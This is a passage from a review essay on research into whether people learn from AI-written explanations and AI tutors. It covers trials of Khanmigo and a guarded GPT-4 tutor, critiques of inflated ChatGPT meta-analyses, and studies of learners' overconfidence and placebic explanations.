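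People with no experience of tutoring maths then read one set of guidance, or none, and replied to five pupils' mistakes. The analysis included 456 people. GPT-4o scored their replies and the experts' replies to the same mistakes from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The table shows how far the novices' scores were below the experts' on average.

| Guidance for the novices | Gap to the experts (points out of 10) |
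|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Three steps from interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's steps, written without seeing any conversations | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's steps from the conversations, limited to three | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o's steps from the conversations, with no limit | −0.09 |

Novices who read the unlimited steps that GPT-4o wrote from the conversations scored about as well as the experts, and their gap was 0.52 points smaller than that of novices who read the experts' own framework. GPT-4o's other two sets of steps did no better than the framework. So the steps helped more than the framework only when GPT-4o had both the experts' conversations and enough space to describe what the experts did.

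The advantage over the experts' framework is less impressive when the scores are separated. Most of it came from the caring score, where the gap was 0.82 points smaller, and the difference in usefulness was not significant (p = 0.646). Usefulness is closer to learning than caring is, because Cho and colleagues defined a useful reply as one that leads pupils to notice and correct their own mistake.

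The steps may explain this result. In the unlimited version, the first step was to acknowledge the pupil's effort and the last was to encourage the pupil, and about 60 percent of the replies from novices who used it began with a phrase such as "Great job" or "Good try". In the experts' framework, encouragement was one of ten strategies to choose from. The experts may have known that praise matters but not thought to list it as a step. A short guide that experts wrote for beginners would have been a fairer comparison than a framework for describing experts' decisions.

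The scoring method also supports conclusions about caring better than conclusions about usefulness. When eight experienced tutors rated a sample of replies, GPT-4o's scores matched theirs more closely for caring (a correlation of 0.79) than for usefulness (0.54). Grok 4 Fast, a model from another company, produced similar results when it did the scoring, which suggests that using GPT-4o both to write the guidance and to score the results did not bias the experiment.

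The experiment shows that people can follow a model's description of a skill well enough to change what they write. No pupils read the novices' replies and then took a test, so it can't show whether children would learn more from them.

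## Trials of AI tutors and the pooled estimates of their effect

Most experiments on AI-written explanations last an hour or less, and the researchers decide what people read and when. In a school, students have to open the chat, ask something useful and read the reply, and keep doing so for months. Trials of AI tutors can show whether they do. Researchers can use an exam the students would have taken anyway as the outcome, and the software can record every message students send.

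These trials are less informative about explanations themselves, because a tutor also supplies practice problems, hints, feedback and sometimes extra time on the subject. If a class that studies blood sugar with an AI tutor does better than a class without one, the tutor's explanations may have helped, or the students may have benefited from answering 40 more questions about insulin. The trial measures only the combined effect, so researchers need other evidence to work out which part was responsible.

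### Tutors that give away the answer

The trial in which unrestricted access to GPT-4 lowered students' later exam scores also tested a guarded tutor. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) reports the trial, which took place in Turkey. According to Tech & Learning, the students were in grades 9 to 11 during the 2023–24 school year, and the researchers preregistered the trial. One group practised maths with a tutor that behaved like ordinary ChatGPT and would give away answers. Another used the guarded tutor, which was developed with input from teachers and instructed to offer hints instead. The control group had only textbooks and notes. Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the university where several of the researchers work, gives the results relative to the control group.

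| Group | Practice, with AI | Exam, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Guarded tutor | 127% better | About the same |

The practice scores alone would have greatly overstated the guarded tutor's benefit. The exam suggests that its safeguards prevented harm but that students learned no more from it than from a textbook. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, suggest that students may have lost interest once they realized the tutor wouldn't give them the answers, though they say the reason is unclear.

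*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews several other experiments that found harm from unrestricted help. In trials by Liu and colleagues (2026) with 1,222 participants in total, AI improved people's performance while they had it but lowered their later unaided performance by about 0.42 SD. The harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions rather than hints. In an experiment by Barcaui (2025) with 120 people, those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later than those who had studied in the traditional way. Asher and colleagues cite a study of chatbot use and note-taking by Kreijkes and colleagues (2026) as evidence that giving students a general-purpose chatbot tends to backfire.

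Professionals learning something new can lose out in the same way. Shen and Tamkin (2026) had software engineers learn an unfamiliar library (a package of ready-made code). Fan reports that engineers with AI assistance scored 17 percent lower on a later quiz, a gap of 0.74 SD, and did not finish the work significantly faster. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, describe the losses as weaker conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging. Weaker debugging is a particular concern because programmers need that skill to check the AI's code.

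Shen and Tamkin then watched screen recordings to see how the engineers had used the AI. Those who stayed engaged with the problem tended to keep their learning, while those who delegated the work tended to lose it. Contractor and Reyes's experiment with undergraduates, in which AI raised test scores overall, had a similar split. According to Fan, the gains were mostly among students who had the AI explain concepts, while students who had it write text lost their gains once they no longer had access to the AI.

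In both experiments the participants chose how to use the AI, so those who delegated may have been less interested in the subject or less able to begin with. Researchers would have to assign the way of using the AI at random to test whether asking for explanations protects learning.

### An experiment that made help more expensive

Wu and colleagues came closer to this by varying the penalty for asking for help. They had 124 US adults with university degrees solve puzzles by putting six objects in the only order that satisfied five rules. Participants first worked without help for about eight minutes. In the 20-minute middle phase, some could ask for AI help, and each request revealed the correct position of one object. The last phase was like the first. Participants earned one point for each solved puzzle and lost either 0.1 or 0.18 points for each request, depending on their group.

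The researchers randomly assigned people to the three groups, so the table shows the effects of access to help at a given price.

| | No AI | Expensive help | Cheap help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 42 | 39 | 43 |
| Average requests for help | – | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| Improvement from first phase to last (correct objects per minute) | 1.95 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Seconds per puzzle in the last phase | 92 | 87 | 112 |

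The pattern is consistent with easy help getting in the way of learning, but the evidence is weak. In the last phase, the groups differed in speed but were equally accurate. The gap in improvement between the cheap-help group and the group without AI was significant only by a lenient standard, a one-sided test with a p-value threshold of 0.10.

The paper's main conclusion is about independent effort, which the study did not randomize. People who spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking for help improved more, while the number of requests they made was unrelated to improvement. The association with time spent working alone is barely distinguishable from zero (0.125, 95 percent interval 0.002 to 0.246). The measure also partly reflects whether people asked for help at all, because it counts the 75 of 124 people who never asked, including all 42 who couldn't, as working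 alone the whole time.

The assistant in this experiment was a simple simulation that was always right and never explained anything. The results are relevant to chatbots that give answers without explaining them, but they can't show whether explaining the same move would have helped people solve the next puzzle.

### A tutor that students rarely asked

Guarded tutors don't give students answers on request, but students may not use them. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) is the largest test of whether they do. It studied Khanmigo, the AI tutor that accompanies practice problems and videos on Khan Academy. Khanmigo responds with hints and questions instead of answers.

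The trial ran for two school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. Students who were behind in maths were already attending daily small-group sessions of 25 to 40 minutes. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The other grades kept their usual sessions, which used teacher-led practice in some schools, other maths software in some, and a mixture in most.

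Students in the chosen grades gained about 0.06 SD per school year on the district's maths test. The estimate was 0.02 SD in the first year and 0.08 SD in the second, when students practised more, but the difference between the years could easily be due to chance. These averages include students who had caught up and left the sessions. In the second year, assigned students were in the programme for about 61 percent of the time, so the implied effect of taking part all year is roughly:

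0.084 / 0.61 = 0.14 SD

In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan wants to "anchor on" this larger figure. Khan founded Khan Academy, which had no part in designing or running the trial. The figure is a reasonable estimate of what a full year might do, but it is the same result rescaled and adds no evidence. It also assumes that students stopped benefiting as soon as they left the programme. If they continued to benefit, 0.14 SD is too high. The researchers had registered the state's annual test as a second main outcome, but its results were not yet available when they published.

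Even the smaller figure is respectable for a programme that costs about $15 per student per year. Intensive human tutoring produces gains of 0.2 to 0.4 SD but costs several thousand dollars. However, the trial can't show that the AI contributed to the gain. The software recorded how 563 students used Khanmigo in the second year. Although 96 percent tried it, the median student wrote to it on about one practice day in three. When an exercise session included an error, the median student sent Khanmigo a message only 17 percent of the time.

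Oreopoulos and Low also classified the messages that students sent during maths exercises.

| Type of message | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A bare answer to Khanmigo's question | 39.4% | "6 x 8" |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% | "Help me check my answer" |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% | "what is perpendicular?" |
| Little effort, or a request for the answer | 12.6% | "idk" |
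| Off the subject | 9.3% | "say a joke" |

The bare answers are hard to interpret. A student who replies "6 x 8" may be doing as little as possible, or may be answering the tutor's question as intended. Still, only about one message in seven showed a student asking about the maths or reasoning through it.

The achievement results also suggest that the gains came from practice rather than conversation with the tutor. Among the students with Khanmigo, those who mastered more skills per week improved more. The number of chats was unrelated to improvement once the researchers controlled for skills mastered. The gain per hour of practice, about 0.007 SD, was within the range that Eames and colleagues (2026) had estimated for Khan Academy without AI (0.005 SD on average and 0.009 in the most efficient classrooms). Neither comparison is randomized, so the tutor may have helped when students used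 it, but they rarely did, and the test scores can be explained without it.

In January 2026, Khan Academy made Khanmigo more visible by having it open by itself shortly after the page loaded, but the researchers detected no change in how often students wrote to it. Use has been low in other programmes too. In one described by LA School Report, students averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, when the programme expected two 30-minute sessions. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology is ready for a keen student, but "most students don't use it that way".

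### Comparing the same practice with and without AI

In the same Tennessee district, Oreopoulos and a different group of colleagues ran an experiment that can separate the effect of the tutor from the effect of practice. They built a maths website, NUMI, which more than 6,000 middle-school students used for one class period in March 2026. All the students had the same videos and the same kinds of problem. After a mistake, students without AI saw a worked solution. Students with AI also had a tutor that led them through the solution after a mistake, and they could ask for a hint about how to start.

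The researchers also required half the students, chosen at random, to get three answers in a row right before moving on, while the others could move on sooner. They randomly assigned each student one of two topics to practise, but tested everyone on both a week later. AI should have raised scores on both topics if it had merely made students more confident or more careful in tests, but only on the practised topic if it had taught them the maths.

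Among students who had to get three problems in a row right, those with AI were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next problem right after an error. They needed about one fewer attempt to reach a correct answer, but took almost three minutes longer. These figures cover only students who made mistakes, and AI affected which students did, so the comparison is not perfectly randomized.

The result was weaker on the test a week later. Among students who needed three correct answers in a row, 40.2 percent of those with AI got the question on their first practised exercise right, compared with 37.0 percent of those without (p = 0.065). The two groups did almost the same on the matching question from the topic they hadn't practised. Without the three-in-a-row rule, AI had no clear effect on test scores. The rule on its own raised the share of students who got three in a row by 29 percentage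 points, but did not improve their scores a week later.

Oreopoulos and colleagues think the rule and the tutor work best together because the rule gives students a reason to understand their mistakes. They registered this prediction in advance, which makes it more credible. However, the gain of about three points is for one question in one part of the experiment, and the corresponding result for the whole test was too imprecise to confirm it. The AI tutor may have added a little to worked solutions, or nothing. Practising the first exercise without AI or the rule raised scores by only about four points, so a single class period left little room for a large effect.

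The experiment also shows that students will use a tutor when it is part of the exercise. Students with AI and the three-in-a-row rule went through an average of 2.3 guided solutions after mistakes, and 42 percent typed at least one substantial message about the maths. In Asher and colleagues' experiment with adults, too, the most successful tutor stepped in after every attempt.

### Tutors built for a particular lesson

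Some trials have found much larger effects. The best known is *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* by Kestin and colleagues (2025), which Oreopoulos and Low describe. Harvard undergraduates took two physics lessons in random order, one in class and one with an AI tutor designed for the course. They learned roughly twice as much with the tutor, according to a test immediately afterwards.

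The comparison was demanding because the class used well-designed active learning, which had led to higher test scores than lectures in Deslauriers and colleagues' Harvard experiment. But a class and a one-to-one tutor differ in many ways besides their explanations. For example, a student with a tutor doesn't have to wait for the rest of the class. Because the test was immediate, the trial also doesn't show how much of the advantage would have lasted.

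Henkel and colleagues (2024) tested Rori, a maths tutor on WhatsApp, in eleven schools in Ghana. Students who used it at school twice a week gained about 0.36 standard deviations more than students who did not use it. Oreopoulos and colleagues describe this tutoring as supplemental, so some of the gain could have come from extra practice.

Tutor CoPilot leaves a human tutor in charge of the conversation and suggests replies. In a randomized trial, it raised the share of students who mastered a topic by four percentage points, with the largest gains among students of the least experienced tutors. Tutors with the AI asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers. This supports the idea that better tutoring techniques improve learning, but a student alone with a chatbot may not respond the same way.

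These results are compatible with those of the Khanmigo trial. Kestin's students had a lesson to complete with the tutor, and Tutor CoPilot's students were already talking to a human tutor. Khanmigo's students had to start the conversation themselves, and most rarely did. The students also differed in background. Harvard undergraduates have shown they can learn from demanding material, while the students in Tennessee were in remedial sessions because they had struggled. The trials can't show which difference matters most.

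### How the pooled estimates became so large

A meta-analysis combines varied results like these by expressing each one as an effect size and taking an average, usually giving more weight to more precise studies. The common measure is Hedges' *g*, an effect size in standard deviations with a small correction for studies with few participants.

Deng and colleagues (2025) pooled 62 articles on ChatGPT in education and reported an average effect of 0.70 on academic performance. Yan and colleagues criticized this estimate for confusing performance with learning. Wang and Fan (2025) pooled 51 studies and reported 0.87 (Wenxiang Fan, not the Fan who reviewed the experiments on skills). Taken literally, either figure would make ChatGPT more effective than intelligent tutoring systems, an older kind of software built specifically to teach.

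Ben Williamson, an education researcher at the University of Edinburgh, told 404 Media that readers had accessed Wang and Fan's article almost 400,000 times within a month (*'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education*, 2026). The journal retracted it on 22 April 2026, citing discrepancies in the analysis that undermined the editor's confidence in the conclusions. The retraction note gave no further details, and Wang and Fan had not responded to the journal.

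Critics had already found problems with the studies that went into the average. Ilkka Tuomi, whom 404 Media also quotes, noted that some came from low-quality and possibly predatory journals. Tuomi added that a good study takes many months to plan and run, so reviews that include experiments from the first weeks after ChatGPT's release are likely to contain poor studies.

Weidlich, Gasevic and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT in Education*, made a more basic objection to Deng and colleagues' estimate. They argued that nobody can interpret an effect unless the study meets three conditions:

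- it describes exactly what the students did with ChatGPT
- it describes what the control group did
- its test is a valid measure of learning

They checked some of the studies behind the estimate and found that only a small minority met all three.

The second condition is important because an average can't remove a bias that many studies share. Suppose that feedback of any kind raises scores by 0.5 SD, and that getting it from ChatGPT adds only another 0.1 SD. If the control group receives no feedback, a study will find:

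effect = 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 SD

Pooling 50 studies with the same flaw makes the estimate more precise, and so more convincing, but the average will still be 0.6 SD, six times ChatGPT's own contribution. This flaw is called confounding, meaning that the comparison mixes the effect of the technology with the effect of something else.

Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026), in *Color Me Confounded*, looked for this problem in the studies from both meta-analyses. For each comparison, they checked whether the two groups had the same teaching methods, time to learn, and amount of practice with the kind of task on the test. They were lenient about teaching methods. If ChatGPT gave students feedback, they counted the methods as the same as long as the control group also received some sort of feedback.

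| | Deng and colleagues (63 comparisons) | Wang and Fan (46 comparisons) |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching methods matched | 11 (17%) | 4 (9%) |
| Teaching methods did not match | 19 (30%) | 17 (37%) |
| Too little information about methods | 33 (52%) | 25 (54%) |
| Study time matched or probably matched | 21 (33%) | 16 (35%) |
| Methods, time and practice all matched | 6 (10%) | 3 (7%) |
| ChatGPT group used ChatGPT during the test | 7 (11%) | 8 (17%) |

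When the two groups were taught differently, the difference nearly always favoured the ChatGPT group (18 of the 19 cases in Deng and colleagues' set, and 16 of the 17 in Wang and Fan's). In one translation study, students in the ChatGPT group could use it to translate the test passage, while the control group had to translate without any technology. The study could therefore show that ChatGPT translates well, but not that the students had learned to translate.

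Given the audit, 0.70 is an unreliable estimate and the true effect could be much smaller, but the audit doesn't prove that ChatGPT has no effect. Lawson and colleagues often lacked the information to judge a study, and if every such study is given the benefit of the doubt, about two-thirds of the comparisons had no known fault. They also can't show that confounding produced the positive results. In Deng and colleagues' set, only one of the 27 comparisons in which students learned significantly more with ChatGPT was known to be fair on all three counts, but none of the nine that found no difference was known to be fair on all three.

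The two meta-analyses also don't confirm each other, because Deng and colleagues had reviewed 31 of Wang and Fan's 51 articles. Lawson and colleagues had to discard four of the remaining 20: a duplicate, a retracted article, a study that didn't compare ChatGPT with a control group, and another meta-analysis.

More recent pooled estimates are lower but still uncertain. Fan reports a 2026 analysis by Strohmaier and colleagues of AI in mathematics education, which found an average effect of 0.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.13 to 0.72. The analysis also found signs of substantial publication bias, meaning that studies with disappointing results were less likely to be published. A review of 56 studies by Liang and colleagues (2026) found that only 21 percent met a minimum standard for number of participants.

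Another meta-analysis, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, found no significant differences in effect by subject, length of the intervention, type of test or version of the model. The studies may be too noisy, or too poorly matched, for real differences to show. This explanation is likelier than that such features matter little, since trials that vary the design of a tutor do find different results.

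Differences in study design explain part of the gap between these averages and the Khanmigo trial's result. An average effect of 0.70 is about ten times larger than 0.06 to 0.08, but the trial used a broad maths test, compared the tutor with active remedial teaching, and included students who barely used the tutor. Many of the pooled studies used tests closely related to what the ChatGPT group had practised. Neither the trial nor the pooled studies measured the effect of reading an AI's explanations.

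### What a fair comparison needs

The right control group depends on the question. A school deciding whether to buy a tutor needs to know whether the whole package works better than its current teaching, and a trial like Oreopoulos and Low's can test that. Lawson and colleagues accept such comparisons as long as researchers attribute the effect to the whole package and not to the technology alone. To find out whether the AI's explanations help, researchers have to keep everything else in the package the same for both groups.

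For the lesson on blood sugar, a fair test might go like this:

1. Both groups answer the same questions in the same software, which shows the correct answer after each mistake.
2. After a mistake, one group also reads a good textbook explanation and the other reads one written by the AI for that student.
3. Both groups have 40 minutes, and the software records how many questions each student answers and how long each explanation stays on the screen.
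4. A week later, everyone answers new questions without AI, some on blood sugar and some on a topic they didn't practise.

A third group that saw only the correct answers would show whether either explanation was better than none. The researchers could also give a fourth group the AI version with a chat, to separate the benefit of conversation from that of the text.

This design needs many students because the effects in the better trials are small. With two groups of equal size, an effect of 0.10 SD is statistically significant only if each group has about 770 students, and a study needs about twice as many per group to have a good chance of detecting it. Adjusting for earlier test scores reduces these numbers, while assigning whole classes rather than individual students increases them. NUMI had enough students but tested each with only four questions. A longer test after several weeks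 of practice would give a clearer answer.

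## Whether readers of AI explanations know how much they have understood

A reader's sense of having understood is a useful guide only if it is accurate. Psychologists use the term "calibration" for how closely confidence matches accuracy. For example, a well-calibrated student who feels 70 percent sure of each of 100 answers gets about 70 of them right.

Measuring calibration takes both a rating and a test, and many studies of explanations collect only the rating.

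### The same text, from a chatbot or on a screen

Aslanov and Felmer (2025), in *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, tested whether getting an explanation from a chatbot makes people overestimate how well they could explain the subject themselves. They gave 102 university students four general-knowledge questions, such as how zips work, and used ChatGPT-4.5 to prepare a detailed answer to each. They randomly assigned the students to three groups. One group put the questions to a customized ChatGPT, which replied with the prepared answers. Another read the same answers on a screen without knowing where they came from, and a control group had nothing to read. The students then rated from 1 to 7 how good an explanation they could give, wrote one, and rated what they had written.

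In most comparisons between a chatbot and another source, the content differs too. If the chatbot's users do worse, the reason may be that its answers were shorter or less accurate. In this experiment, two of the groups had identical text, so the content can't explain any difference between them.

The students' ratings fell after they tried to explain, and fell most in the chatbot group. The drop there was 0.54 points larger than in the group that read the same text (95 percent interval about 0.05 to 1.03) and 0.90 points larger than in the control group (about 0.41 to 1.39). The chatbot group also wrote shorter explanations than the group that read the same text. According to *Overconfidence without Understanding*, which describes the same experiment, the chatbot group's explanations were less accurate too.

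The accuracy result matters because a drop in self-ratings is ambiguous. Meyers and colleagues found that people also lower their ratings after explaining something unrelated. But that general loss of confidence should have affected all three groups about equally, and it can't account for the less accurate explanations.

It isn't clear why the chatbot made a difference. Students may skim a chat reply more than a page of text, or they may have trusted the answers more because they came from ChatGPT. They may also have felt that they knew something because they could easily ask for it. An experiment in which both groups knew the source and read for the same length of time would rule out some of these possibilities. The estimated difference between the two groups with the same text is also imprecise, and the true difference could be close to zero.

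### AI summaries and web links

People who search the web have to choose pages, read them and combine the information. An AI summary does most of this for them. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments on the consequences.

*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first few experiments. In one, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted advice on planting a vegetable garden. They learned about the subject from either ChatGPT or Google and then wrote the advice. In another, 1,979 people typed a single query and saw the same facts either as a set of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. A third experiment, on healthy living, compared ordinary Google results with Google's AI summaries.

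People who used AI summaries spent less time learning about a subject and writing advice on it than people who used web search. Their advice was shorter, less original and more alike from person to person, and they felt less ownership of it. The pattern persisted when the summaries included live web links. In a further experiment, 1,501 people judged the advice without knowing how the writers had learned about the subject. They rated the advice from users of AI summaries as less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025).

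These results suggest, but don't establish, that people who read AI summaries learned less. Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow* explains that the researchers assessed depth of knowledge from participants' own reports, human judges' evaluations and software that analysed the writing. Short, generic advice could come from someone who knows little about gardening or from someone who didn't want to write more. Hedrih notes that participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice. A short quiz on when to plant tomatoes and how often to water them would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

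The users of AI summaries also reported learning fewer new things, so they seem to have had some idea of the difference. This is compatible with Aslanov and Felmer's result, because a person can correctly sense that they learned little from a summary and still overestimate how well they could explain the subject.

### Explanations of an algorithm

Researchers had already found overconfidence among people who read explanations of how a computer program makes decisions. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) asked people to imagine lending money through a website. An algorithm predicted the risk that each applicant would miss a repayment, and a table showed how much each fact about the applicant had raised or lowered the predicted risk. For one applicant, having three or more dependants lowered it by 7 percentage points from a starting value of 32 percent.

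Each of these explanations covered a single applicant, and participants had to work out how the algorithm treated applicants in general. They rated their understanding on a 7-point scale at several stages. One study had 40 participants, mostly students, with a researcher present on a video call. The other had 107 participants, who worked online on their own and first saw the predictions without explanations. The table shows average ratings.

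| Stage | With a researcher | Alone online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| After seeing the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing how the algorithm works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting its output for new applicants | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing the correct answers | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations made the online participants feel they understood the algorithm better. Once they had seen their test results, however, they rated their understanding lower than they had before reading any explanation. They had got an average of 2.66 of the eight predictions right, compared with 2.85 for those with a researcher and 1.86 for random guessing. So participants had learned something, but much less than their ratings implied. (A rating of 4 meant that they thought they understood the relative importance of the different facts.)

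Writing an explanation significantly lowered participants' ratings of their own understanding only when a researcher was present. Those participants spent an average of 10.9 minutes on the explanation, compared with 6.7 minutes for people working alone, so people may need to make a serious attempt before they notice the gaps in their understanding. The researcher's presence might also have made them more modest. Making predictions did not lower ratings in either study until participants saw the answers, so people can evidently make a wrong prediction without realizing it.

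Chromik and colleagues' explanations were coloured tables of numbers, not paragraphs from a language model, and fluent prose could produce more overconfidence or less.

### Explanations with nothing in them

If people can't tell how much they have learned from an explanation, they may be just as happy with one that contains no information. In a classic demonstration of something similar, published in 1978 by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, an experimenter asked to go ahead of people at a photocopier, sometimes adding "because I have to make copies". This sounds like a reason but adds nothing, since everyone at a photocopier has to make copies. People were still willing to accept it when the favour was small. Researchers now use the term "placebic explanation", after the placebo in medicine, for a text that has the form of an explanation but no useful information.

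Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, compared placebic explanations with useful ones in a task about Social Security, the US public pension. Retirees who claim later receive larger monthly payments but for fewer years, so the best age to claim depends partly on how long they will live. In each practice problem, the 189 participants chose the best age for an invented person or couple and then saw the right answer. They were split into three equal groups. One saw only the answer, one also received a placebic explanation from an "AI agent", and one received a useful explanation from the agent instead. For someone who should wait until 70, the placebic version began "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run". The useful version said that this person would live a long time and should therefore wait for higher payments.

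Everyone then solved ten new problems without help. People who had read useful explanations missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years for those who read placebic ones (p = 0.0025) and 2.87 for those who read none. Yet the two groups given explanations rated their satisfaction with the agent within half a point of each other on a 7-point scale.

Shymanski and colleagues found much the same with chess puzzles in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025). Some players received useful explanations, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn", while others received placebic ones, such as "This move is the most advantageous". The placebic group scored at least as well as the others during practice, but later scored lower than the useful-explanation group on puzzles without help. The two groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction or in how much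 they thought the explanations had helped. The chess result is less reliable because the researchers excluded many unfinished or careless attempts, leaving only 70 people in the analysis of the test.

In both experiments, placebic explanations made people no more satisfied with the practice session than no explanation, so the results don't show that people will accept any explanation. In the pension task, people tended to rate the useful explanations as more helpful, by about 0.3 SD. The difference was not significant (p = 0.091), but a larger experiment might have confirmed it. Shymanski and colleagues cite other research with mixed results. Eiband and colleagues (2019) found that placebic explanations raised people's trust in a nutrition app as much as real ones did, but Nourani and colleagues (2019) found that people were more confident when a program's explanations of how it classified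 images were meaningful.

The researchers wrote all the explanations in the pension and chess experiments. A language model's explanations usually contain some information, so they probably fall between the two types. The experiments show that readers can be equally satisfied with explanations that help and explanations that don't, whoever wrote them.

### Ratings without a test

Many studies would not detect this problem because they collect only ratings. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026), 128 people looked at charts that, much like Chromik and colleagues' table, explain how an algorithm reached its decisions. Such charts are hard for non-experts to read. Each person saw some charts alone and others with an explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent language model.

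The written explanations raised participants' ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points and their trust in the algorithm by 0.26 points, both on 5-point scales. The increase appeared in all seven scenarios and was largest for people with the least experience of such charts. The researchers preregistered the experiment, so there is little doubt that the explanations raised the ratings.

Several different things could have produced the improvement, however:

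- the text helped people to read the charts correctly
- the text made people feel better informed without helping them, as a placebic explanation might
- people saw charts with and without text, and guessed that the ones with text should get higher ratings

The ratings can't distinguish these possibilities. Chromik and colleagues' online participants also rated their understanding higher after seeing explanations, then changed their minds when they saw their test results. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't objectively measure what people understood. They could have done so by asking participants to predict the algorithm's decision in a new case. A third set of charts, with placebic text, would have shown how much of the increase came simply from having an explanation there.

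The increase in trust is even harder to interpret, because more trust is an improvement only if the algorithm is trustworthy. Truss and colleagues also report that the explanations increased trust partly by increasing perceived understanding. But that analysis compares two ratings by the same person, who might have scored both higher simply because they liked the text.

As in the Harvard physics classes, the group that gives higher ratings can learn less. In *More polished, not necessarily more learned*, undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported more mental engagement on a questionnaire but did worse on a test than students who studied in traditional ways.

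### When confidence does follow learning

In some experiments, readers judged their own learning correctly. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, people who read explanations of maths problems learned more than people who saw only answers, and they also felt that they had learned more. In Shymanski and colleagues' pension task, people who made smaller errors on the test were more likely to say that the practice session had prepared them well (a correlation of −0.39 between error and rating) and that the explanations had helped (−0.32).

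The timing probably explains much of this. Participants in the pension task gave their ratings after the software had shown them the size of each error on the test, so they had evidence of how well they had learned. Their enjoyment of the agent and satisfaction with it were almost unrelated to their errors (correlation −0.07). A researcher who wants ratings that reflect learning should therefore ask about learning, and do so after a test with feedback. Even then, the ratings may reflect how well each person did more than how good the explanation was.

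People get much less useful feedback when an AI helps them produce the answers. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes a study of about 500 people in which participants did better with ChatGPT but overestimated how well they had done. PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* reports that they were highly confident whether an answer was right or wrong. Most participants copied questions into the chat and accepted the replies without much checking.

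### Ways to correct overconfidence

Klopukh (2026), in *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Generated Study Tools on Learning and Metacomprehension*, tested a simple remedy with 273 psychology students. They read six passages on natural and social science, predicted their score on a test of each, and then studied each passage again for five minutes. One group only reread the passages. A second group also had a study guide, written by ChatGPT, that summarized the passage in outline form. The third group had the same guide with 20 blanks and filled each blank by choosing from four words. All the students then predicted their scores again and took a multiple-choice test.

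The three groups did about equally well on the test but predicted different scores. The table shows how many percentage points the average prediction was above the actual score.

| | Rereading | Study guide | Study guide with blanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction after first reading | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Prediction after studying | 11 | 15 | 6 |

Rereading and the plain study guide left students more overconfident than the guide with blanks did. After Klopukh adjusted for students' first predictions, students overestimated their scores by 12 points after rereading, 14 after using the plain guide and 6 after using the guide with blanks. The first row of the table may understate how overconfident the first predictions were, because students took only one test, at the end, and might have scored lower straight after the first reading.

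Removing overconfidence on average doesn't mean that students know what to study next. Suppose a student predicts 80 percent on each of three passages and scores 90, 70 and 50, an average of 70. The student is overconfident by:

80 − 70 = 10 percentage points

Lowering every prediction to 70 would remove the student's average overconfidence, but the student still couldn't tell that the third passage needs more work than the first. Klopukh also measured this ability, by checking whether students gave higher ratings to the passages on which they later scored higher. Students given blanks were somewhat better at this than students who reread, but the evidence that they were better than students given the plain study guide was weak. The blanks may therefore have worked mainly by making students more cautious.

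The blanks improved scores only on questions about the missing words, and students enjoyed the plain guide more. Although students enjoyed both guides more than rereading, they rated all three methods about equally helpful for learning, which matched their scores.

Klopukh also reviews older research on methods that need no AI. Griffin and colleagues (2008) found that readers judged their understanding more accurately when they had to explain to themselves, while rereading, what each paragraph meant and what it added to the passage. In other experiments, readers judged better after writing a summary, listing a few keywords or trying to recall the passage. They also judged better when they knew whether the test would cover details or inferences and had practised with sample questions. Someone who expects to need only the facts may feel ready for a test that requires applying the idea.

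These methods all make readers produce something before they rate their understanding. Chromik and colleagues' results suggest two refinements, though the experiment was not designed to test either. Readers should make a proper attempt, since the people who wrote explanations alone and more quickly barely changed their ratings. Readers who make a prediction should also see the right answer before they rate their understanding. A chatbot could ask one new question after each explanation, show the answer once the reader has replied, and then ask whether the explanation helped.

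## How explanations change people's judgment of AI answers

Someone reviewing an AI's answer may learn nothing from the explanation but still use it to decide whether to accept the answer. Suppose an AI gives a pharmacist 100 yes-or-no answers to review about whether patients can safely take two drugs together, and 80 are correct. The invented figures below compare the pharmacist's decisions with and without explanations.

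| | Answers only | Answers with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 64 of 80 (80%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 8 of 20 (40%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Errors caught | 12 | 6 |
| Correct decisions | 64 + 12 = 76 | 72 + 6 = 78 |

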